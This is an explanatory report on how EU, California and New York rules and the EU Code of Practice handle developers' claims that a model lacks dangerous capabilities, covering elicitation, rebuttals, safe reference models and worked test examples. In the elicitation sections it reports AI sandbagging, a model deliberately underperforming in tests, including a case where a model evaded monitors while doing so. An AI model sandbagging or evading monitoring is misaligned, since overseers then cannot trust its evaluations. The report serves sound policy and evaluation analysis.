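# How regulators and codes of practice treat claims that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities

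## Claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and the rules that receive them

An inability claim is a statement by the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that the model lacks the capability needed to cause a given serious harm, such as a biological attack. Developers usually make these claims in a system card, the technical document they publish alongside a new model. Most are below-threshold conclusions, meaning that the developer assessed the model and found that it does not reach a stated capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer says that extra safeguards or a halt are needed. Developers seldom say outright that a model cannot do something. The European Union, California and New York have all adopted rules since 2024 that bear on how developers reach and report such conclusions, and Illinois also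 has a frontier AI law. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some of the same models by agreement with the developers.

### A below-threshold conclusion and its parts

The American company Anthropic concluded in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". CB-2 is the higher of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's safety policy, and it concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model to take a new agent from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

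A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Engineers break it into a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this structure to AI and gives "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as a sample claim. For Mythos 5.1, the harm is a catastrophic attack with a novel weapon, and the claim is that the model cannot replace a specialist the attackers lack.

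The evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. None gave it a 4, which means rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2, which means help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

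In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant pathology specialists, and the other three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

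The model did not fail the automated tests for CB-2 either. It scored above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on a task of modelling and designing RNA sequences, and one of its runs beat the best participant at prediction. It also passed Anthropic's benchmark on a task about the protein shells of harmless viruses.

Anthropic treats those automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, so passing them does not by itself show that the model has crossed the threshold. It concluded that the model could not stand in for a top specialist because of weaknesses that human reviewers saw. The model rarely produced a new idea. It went along with weak plans until someone challenged it, sometimes misreported what published papers had found, and presented guesses as firm figures in laboratory protocols. An outsider would most want to examine whether these failures in front of reviewers show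 that the model lacks the ability.

### Why the claim is hard to check

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but repeated failures don't prove that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the way to draw it out. The strength of a claim that a model lacks an ability therefore depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to do the most it can in a test, for example through better prompts, further training, tools or more computing time.

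The Mythos 5.1 card shows that the same model can score differently under different test conditions. Anthropic ran the RNA task a second time, giving the model eight graded reports from an older model's attempts and 24 hours of tool use instead of two, and its scores improved on every metric. Anthropic also writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. Attackers face the same difficulty, which is some reassurance, but it is also a reason to doubt that the testers saw the model's best performance. Anthropic reports that better prompting and software helped somewhat with the weaknesses that decided the CB-2 question, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained after persistent effort.

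Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is, so Anthropic's reviewers generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes the model refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspects that it also showed the disqualifying weaknesses more strongly than the released model does, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in the result.

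A model may also deliberately underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra could do this without the company's monitors detecting it. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is not evidence that Astra underperformed in its actual capability tests. But it does mean that a low score could understate a model's ability even when monitors detect no sandbagging.

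The developer chooses which harms to look for, words the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and interprets the results, and it earns money if the answer is favourable. It can also revise the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. A revision may well be an improvement, but it makes one model's result harder to compare with the next model's.

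CB-2 is also a matter of judgment, and no score triggers it. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also placed the next upgrade after Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2 when it came out in November. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but asked what higher number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a real step change in advance. The complaint seems fair, because Anthropic has placed three successive models below CB-2, each at least modestly more capable than the last, and nobody outside the company can state precisely where the threshold is.

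Inability claims still have some value, because developers do sometimes announce that a model has crossed a threshold, even though doing so has disadvantages for them. OpenAI did this for Astra's hacking ability.

### "Cannot" and "can, but safeguards stop it"

A safeguard keeps people from using an ability the model has, or limits the damage if they try. Examples include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. A developer who relies on safeguards is making a different claim from one who says the model lacks the ability, though both may conclude that the risk is low.

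A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model does so, and conservatively treats it as if it does. Its case for release on this point consists of real-time filters, access controls, rewards for people who report flaws, plans for responding quickly to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and security for the weights. The company rates the remaining risk as low but not negligible. OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Astra, which met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, with stronger protections.

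Some statements claim neither that a model has a dangerous capability nor that it lacks one. Earlier in 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. A developer who cannot rule out a capability has to plan as if the model had it.

Better elicitation can show that an inability claim is false, and if the developer kept safeguards weak because it thought them unnecessary, little will then prevent misuse. A safeguard claim fails when someone finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. A true inability claim would still hold after a theft, at least until the thief trained the model further.

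A claim that a model lacks a capability applies to every product built on that model, but the case for safeguards has to be made for each product separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Developers can also combine an inability claim with safeguards. Anthropic put extra restrictions on Mythos 5.1's biology abilities even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2.

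### The instruments

The rules differ in legal force and in the size of model they cover. Most use training computation to decide who is covered. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and it is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who is covered | Start | Supervising body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
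| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Signatories whose models fall under those rules | Published July 2025 | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services for incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | Same computation and revenue lines as California | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
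| Testing agreements with UK AISI and CAISI | Voluntary | Developers that agree to testing | Latest CAISI agreements announced May 2026 | The institutes run tests and do not license models |

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but it gives little detail on how, so the Code supplies it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must follow the Act even if they decline to sign the Code.

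The duties took effect before the Commission could enforce them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

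California's law relies mainly on disclosure through published frameworks and transparency reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts this with the annual independent audits that an earlier bill, vetoed by the governor, would have required. New York passed a stricter act, then amended it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended act has the same revenue threshold as California's law, lower penalties than the original act, and enforcement from January 2027.

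The testing agreements are not legislation. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart, CAISI, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported a total of more than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which is necessary for testing the models' abilities rather than their safeguards.

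### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

An inability claim matters legally only if the harm it concerns is one the law covers. European and American legislators drew that boundary differently.

| | Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Catastrophic risk (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the risk | The "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models | A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model |
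| Harm | Significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | A foreseeable and material risk of contributing to mass casualties (the line is 50 people killed or seriously injured) or $1 billion in damage |
| Route | Any, if the effects can spread at scale through the products and services built on the model | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human involvement; or escape from the control of the developer or user |

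Under the American definition, a risk must involve harm on the stated scale by one of the listed routes. The European definition contains no figure and no list of routes. The Code narrows it in practice by requiring signatories always to assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three have close counterparts in the state laws. Manipulation has none, so a finding that a model cannot manipulate people on a large scale matters far more in the EU than in California.

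Neither definition distinguishes known weapons from novel ones. Anthropic drew the line between CB-1 and CB-2 itself, and a model below CB-2 may still help with a known weapon in ways that both definitions cover. Finding that a model is below CB-2 therefore resolves only part of the legal question, and Anthropic depends on its safeguards for the rest.

### Who has signed the Code

As of September 2026, the European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which governs inability claims, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's remaining duties. Meta, which said in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Any of these four companies that offers a model above the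 10^25 threshold in the EU must still account for the model's risks to the AI Office, but it can do so by means other than the Code.

The practical effect of these instruments on a conclusion like the one about Mythos 5.1 depends on what the developer must show before it may rely on the conclusion, who else checks the model, and who has the power to find the conclusion wrong and enforce that finding.

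## Exemptions for models said to be less capable

In the EU, a claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities can affect which duties apply to it. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider can ask the Commission to remove a model from the systemic risk category. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a signatory can treat a new model as no riskier than an earlier one and skip some of the checks. In both cases, the provider usually argues that its model is no more capable than certain other models, which does not show that it cannot help anyone build a weapon.

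### The presumption of systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is in the systemic risk category if it has the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The Commission can adjust this figure, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through secondary legislation called delegated acts.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually know in advance, because they reserve computing power long before they use it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should therefore estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. In the notice,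 the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was reached. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total, since later training counts towards it.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so they are the best available indication of how it will treat a rebuttal.

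### What a rebuttal must show

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, a provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notice that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider must produce the evidence. The guidelines say the Commission will consider whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which suggests that a provider with a borderline case will lose.

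The main way to rebut the presumption is to show that the model's capabilities fall short of the most advanced models'. The Commission expects providers to submit what they know about the model's abilities, including benchmark results. If training is unfinished, the provider can submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from the results of smaller training runs. The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to describe anything else that bears on capability:

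- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the amount of training data and how the provider selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the tools it is likely to use and how much text it can take in at once

The Commission also considers how far a model's training computation exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations therefore has a stronger case for exemption than one trained with 20 times the threshold.

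The timing weakens this evidence. A provider submits its rebuttal with the notice, which may be due before training starts, so it may have to argue from predictions about a model that does not yet exist. For existing models, the guidelines do not say how thoroughly a provider must try to draw out a model's abilities in benchmark tests. A provider that makes little effort will get lower scores, which help its case. The Commission can discount poor tests only if it notices that they are poor.

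A provider could also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out the most obvious such argument, that safeguards make the model safe. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can later use its safeguards to show how it has met its duties, but not to gain an exemption from them. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

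The Commission judges "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and expects the threshold to rise as models improve. A model that was among the best in 2025 might fall below the threshold in 2027 while remaining just as useful to someone planning an attack. One defence is that attackers would by then have access to stronger models, so the older one would add little to the danger. This defence is weaker if the stronger models have good safeguards and the older one has none. A successful rebuttal therefore shows that a model is behind the frontier, but does not establish whether it could contribute to serious harm.

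### Rejection, acceptance and designation

Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear the provider's response and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. The provider must comply with the systemic risk duties from the moment the model meets the legal condition, even while the Commission is considering a rebuttal.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for instance if further training makes the model much more capable than forecast. It must also do so if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. The guidelines treat everything a provider later builds on the same main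 training run as one model, so a provider cannot avoid these rules by renaming an upgraded version.

The Commission can still place a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the presumption is meant to catch. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision.

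The Commission can also designate a model if the provider failed to give the required notification. The duties then date from when the model first met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider. A provider that doesn't notify because it considers its model too weak therefore takes a larger risk than one that notifies and argues for an exemption.

If the Commission designates a model based on Annex XIII, the provider can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that arose after the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a provider whose rebuttal failed, or whose notified model has since fallen well behind the frontier.

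### Use of the rebuttal so far

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a provider attempting a rebuttal. This is weak evidence that none has tried, because even a successful rebuttal could leave no public trace. Providers submit their notices through EU SEND, which the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes as confidential. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require a list of exempted models.

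The AI Office has begun to look at how providers classify their models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the first information requests show the office expects providers to have already checked their models against the systemic risk criteria. Providers of models in the systemic risk category received extra questions about their duties.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They also suggested raising the threshold or using measures other than computation.

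The Commission published its guidelines the same month. They set out a procedure but no deadline for a decision, so it is not clear that the mechanism is fast. It is also poorly suited to sorting hundreds of ordinary models, because providers may use it only "exceptionally". If the chairs' forecast is right, the Commission will have to accept rebuttals routinely, raise the threshold, or impose duties designed for a handful of frontier developers on many others.

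### Safe reference models

Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) applies to models that remain in the systemic risk category. It lets a signatory rely on work it has already done for a comparable model. The signatory first identifies a "safe reference model", then shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer". It does this separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for biological risk but not for cyber offence.

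A model can serve as a safe reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. Either it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, the signatory has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The signatory knows enough about it, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
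3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the Code, a signatory is presumed to know enough about its own models. It is also presumed to know enough about another company's model if it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A signatory would therefore usually need more than the public documentation to use a competitor's model as its reference.

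### Similarly safe or safer models

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. **Risk scenarios.** After going through the Code's process for identifying risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. **Benchmarks.** On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks, all of the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
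3. **Other differences.** The signatory knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

The signatory must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information, when it judges the benchmarks, the other differences and its knowledge of the reference model.

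The Code treats each version of a model separately in these comparisons, so a signatory can compare a small or fine-tuned version with the larger original. The third condition also takes safeguards into account. A reference model may be quite capable of causing harm and still count as safe because its safeguards make the risk acceptable. A new model with the same abilities and equally good safeguards could then qualify. A claim that a model is "similarly safe" is therefore broader than a claim that it lacks dangerous capabilities, and it can rest on the kind of safeguard argument that the Commission refuses to consider in an Article 52 rebuttal.

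### What the status waives

| Duty | Where the status removes it |
|---|---|
| Testing by independent external evaluators as part of the full assessment | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for external evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| An updated Model Report at least every six months for the signatory's most capable models | Only if the model qualifies on every systemic risk the signatory has identified |
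| A public summary of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
| A public summary of the Framework | Only if all of the signatory's models are similarly safe or safer |

Some of these exemptions save less effort than they appear to. The six-monthly update applies only to a signatory's most capable models, which are less likely to have an equally capable predecessor. Signatories must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The waiver of external evaluation matters most because it saves the most effort and removes the most scrutiny.

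The signatory must still identify the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its use of the status. It must also update the report if an event such as a serious incident materially undermines that justification. The Code does not expressly waive the developer's own evaluations, but Appendix 2 refers to "reduced" parts of the assessment, and a signatory need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, so its internal testing may also be lighter in practice.

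If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another reference or to complete everything it skipped. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about that time. At that pace, newer models could surpass the signatory's model before the skipped checks are due. The signatory must still respond to new evidence of unacceptable risk during those months, but outside evaluators may not have tested the model yet.

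The Code separately exempts some models from its security duties, which protect against theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one already freely available. The exemption lists no benchmarks and no margin for error, although a model can be worse overall and still better at one dangerous task.

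### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model and has a safe reference model for biological risk. The developer runs three relevant benchmarks, each scored out of 100.

| Benchmark | Reference model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 62 | 61 | −1 |
| Experiment planning | 48 | 47 | −1 |
| Finding faults in laboratory protocols | 71 | 73 | +2 |

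The third score may not meet the benchmark condition. The condition applies to every score, so the two small drops cannot offset the rise. The developer can still claim the status if the 2-point gain is within a negligible margin of error, or if it is minor and does not materially increase the risk.

The strength of the evidence for a gain depends partly on the size of the test. If the third benchmark has 200 questions, each marked right or wrong, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be chance. With 5,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and the same lead is probably a real improvement.

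The smaller test should not help a developer who might prefer it for that reason, because the 200-question result is also compatible with a true gain of 10 points. An error that large is not negligible, and the Code requires a wide margin for this kind of uncertainty. The sensible response would be to test the model on more questions.

If the gain is real, the developer has to decide whether it matters. Two more correct answers in every hundred might reflect better recall of textbook facts, or they might mean that the model can now spot the one mistake that usually causes novices to fail. Someone has to read the answers to find out which, because the score would be the same in either case. If the answers show a new and useful skill, the third condition, on other known differences, is also in doubt.

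The developer can decide for itself that a model is similarly safe, skip external evaluation for biological risk and release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. It normally sends the office its justification, as part of the Model Report, by the day of release. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later. It must send an interim report instead, but that report does not have to include the justification. The office might therefore not learn why there was no external evaluation until people were already using the model.

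### Whether the comparison can be relied on

The exemption makes the most sense for a family of models. A developer that releases a large model and two smaller models made by similar methods learns little by repeating every expensive test on the smaller two. The Code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most risks, and qualified outside evaluators are in limited supply. Exempting the weaker models gives evaluators more time to test the one most likely to be dangerous.

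The treatment of older models is harder to defend. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code or a Model Report. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time, so their developers could consider using them as references. Until the August 2027 deadline for models from that period, a developer could skip external evaluation of a new model because it resembles an older one that nobody has fully assessed under the Code.

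This had a practical reason, since the Code would otherwise have had no reference models when it took effect. The problem should also shrink over time, because a new flagship model will rarely score as low as one from early 2025. The problem matters more for the cheaper models that developers release in larger numbers.

Comparing a new model with a reference model also carries over any mistakes in how the reference model was assessed. If the original testers failed to draw out a dangerous ability, a new model with the same hidden ability will look similarly safe. Even carefully measured benchmark scores for the two models will not reveal the error.

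Light benchmarks may also miss an important gain in capability. Weaknesses that human reviewers saw, rather than automated scores, decided the CB-2 question for Mythos 5.1. A successor could overcome some of those weaknesses without scoring higher, particularly on a test where both models score near the maximum. The Code partly addresses this by requiring that the benchmarks meet its general standards for evaluation and that the developer consider other known differences. But a developer that has run only light tests is less likely to know about such differences.

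External evaluation is one way to find such differences. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that wider access for outside testers reduces false negatives, where tests miss a dangerous ability that a model has. The paper also reports that outside testers typically get limited access, information and time. Waiving external evaluation may therefore lose less in practice than in theory, although that is more a reason to improve the evaluation than to skip it.

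The wording also lets developers decide which benchmarks are "relevant", which error is "negligible" and which increase in risk is "material". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues more generally that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories that use Appendix 2, since they must justify the status in the Model Report and keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks. The criticism is stronger when applied to disclosure to anyone other than the AI Office. The status can remove external testing, evaluator access and the public summary all at once, which leaves the AI Office as the only outside body sure to see the developer's justification.

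Small gains could also add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. The Code does not expressly forbid this, but a reference released after July 2025 must have undergone the full assessment, and the Code describes similarly safe models as not having undergone all of it. The better reading is that such a model cannot become a reference until the developer has completed the missing parts.

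### Fixed lines in the American states

California and New York use computation and revenue to decide who their laws cover, so a claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities doesn't affect coverage. Neither of these laws, nor Illinois's, is known to have a procedure like the Article 52 rebuttal.

The results can differ from the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but falls below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, whatever it can do. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is above the threshold in both states, even if it turns out to be mediocre. In the EU, its provider could at least try to rebut the presumption, although the amount of computation would count against the rebuttal.

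Fixed thresholds are easy to apply and leave little to dispute, since nobody has to judge a model's capability to know which rules govern it. But they are crude measures of capability. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build a dangerous model using fewer than 10^26 operations, although the EU can use its designation power to cover such a model. The revenue threshold is even less related to capability, because two developers with equally capable models can have different duties if only one earns enough to cross it.

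## What the EU Code accepts as evidence that a capability is absent

A developer that has signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market. Its tests must meet Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3, which contain no separate rule for negative results. These requirements matter most for negative results, though, because careless testing usually makes a model look less capable than it is.

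Developers also run lighter checks during training, such as automated tests, and these need not meet Appendix 3. A worrying score can trigger a fuller assessment, but developers must still do the assessment before release even if the scores are reassuring.

Measure 3.2 lets the developer choose the test methods. Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, attempts by hired attackers to misuse the model, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. The developer must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities, so a low score on a fixed set of questions is not enough by itself. The test design must take account of outside information, such as research literature and the abilities of other models.

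### Rigour

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. The definitions below follow the glossary that Samwald and colleagues wrote for the Code.

| Quality | Definition | A negative result that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, and free from flaws of method that could undermine them | The model answered ten questions, or graders counted its refusals as wrong answers |
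| External validity | The results are well enough calibrated to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | The model failed without the tools that its users will have |
| Reproducibility | Other people can obtain consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | The low score came from a single run that nobody else could repeat |

A developer can show internal validity through large samples, repeated runs under different conditions and close reading of the model's outputs. Sample size matters a great deal when a model fails every time. If it fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, which would be useful to a hacker who can keep trying. A hundred failures are compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

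External validity is harder to show. The Code suggests documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing biology tests provide no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because the tests provide little information either way. Models also quickly reach top scores on the public benchmarks. A developer therefore cannot treat the lack of strong evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

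Data from real use can complement tests done before release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office presented usage data this way in a discussion with signatories in July. For a new model, this data is not available until after the release decision.

Under the Code, reproducibility requires only that others could obtain the same result. A developer can show this through independent reproduction, by using public tools, or by securely giving the AI Office its data, code and methods. Reproducibility is the weakest protection against a false negative, because a test that misses a capability will produce the same low score each time.

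### The duty to draw out abilities

Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The aim is to measure the full range of abilities that people can likely get from the model, which is less than everything it could do in theory. Developers must use techniques that minimise the risk that testers fail to draw out an ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. The Code's examples of these techniques are changing the computing time available during the test, relaxing rate limits, writing better prompts, further training (fine-tuning), and adding tools or scaffolding (software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and retry).

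The Code also sets two minimum requirements:

- The developer must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in its own risk scenarios.
- It must match the way people will use the model, including its tools and scaffolding. This covers products the developer is planning or considering. It also covers known uses of similar models, unless the developer can exclude a similar use of its own.

The first minimum depends on who the developer expects to misuse the model. The Code describes the outsiders who might steal a model as about ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million and several months, but it has no such description of the people who might misuse one. A developer that assumes only unskilled people will try faces an easier test, although it must still meet the general state-of-the-art requirement.

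If a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, any attacker with some skill and computing power can fine-tune the model. A developer that tested such a model without fine-tuning it would struggle to argue that its tests matched what attackers could do.

Sandbagging is harder to deal with, particularly as models get better at recognising tests. The Code suggests measuring and reducing a model's ability to evade oversight. But it only asks developers to minimise the risk of deception, so a test can meet the standard even if some of that risk remains.

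### Staff, access and time

Under Appendix 3.4, testing teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, having developed a published and respected test method, or three years of work in the field.

The teams need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activity and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They also need relevant information, such as past test results, and enough computing power for long test runs and repeat tests.

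The Code's most useful rule for negative results requires developers to fund enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". A model's failure on a test therefore counts as evidence that it lacks the capability only after someone has checked why it failed.

The Code suggests 20 business days for most risks. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. The figure is an example rather than a fixed minimum, and a new kind of test may need longer.

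### An invented example: a failed hacking test

Suppose a developer gives a new model 40 hacking tasks on a practice network. The developer tests the version it plans to sell, with refusal training and filters in place. The model gets one attempt at each task and a limit of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It solves two tasks, a score of 5%, and the developer concludes that the model is far below its 50% threshold.

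An engineer then reads the logs.

| What happened | Tasks | What it reveals about ability | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or a filter stopped it | 14 | Nothing | Use the version with the fewest safeguards |
| It ran out of tokens while still working | 12 | Very little | Raise the limit |
| The test software crashed | 3 | Nothing | Fix the bug and repeat |
| It gave a wrong answer or gave up | 9 | Some evidence of inability | Allow more attempts, improve the prompts and tools, try fine-tuning |
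| It solved the task | 2 | It can do this task | Repeat to see how reliably |

The model got a fair attempt at only 11 of the 40 tasks and solved two of them, or 18%. That rate is a poor estimate for the whole set, since tasks that fit within a small token limit are probably easier.

The nine real failures are also weaker evidence than they look. A model with a 15% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 80% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Attackers can often keep trying because they can see when a break-in has worked.

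The test therefore fails the Code's standard in several ways. The refusals and crashes undermine its internal validity. If customers will use the model inside a coding agent with a much larger budget, the test lacks external validity and breaks the rule on expected use. The attackers in the developer's scenario could probably use more than 50,000 tokens, and if so, the test also breaks the rule on matching them.

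The Code doesn't specify how many tokens or attempts the rerun should use. A sensible approach would be to raise both until the score stops improving, or until the cost is well beyond what the attackers in the scenario could pay. The developer should also check for sandbagging, for example by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. A sudden jump in score after a little training would suggest that the model already had the skill.

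If the new score is 60%, the original conclusion was wrong. If it is 12% after all this work, the developer has real evidence that the capability is below the threshold, but it must still leave a margin for whatever the tests missed.

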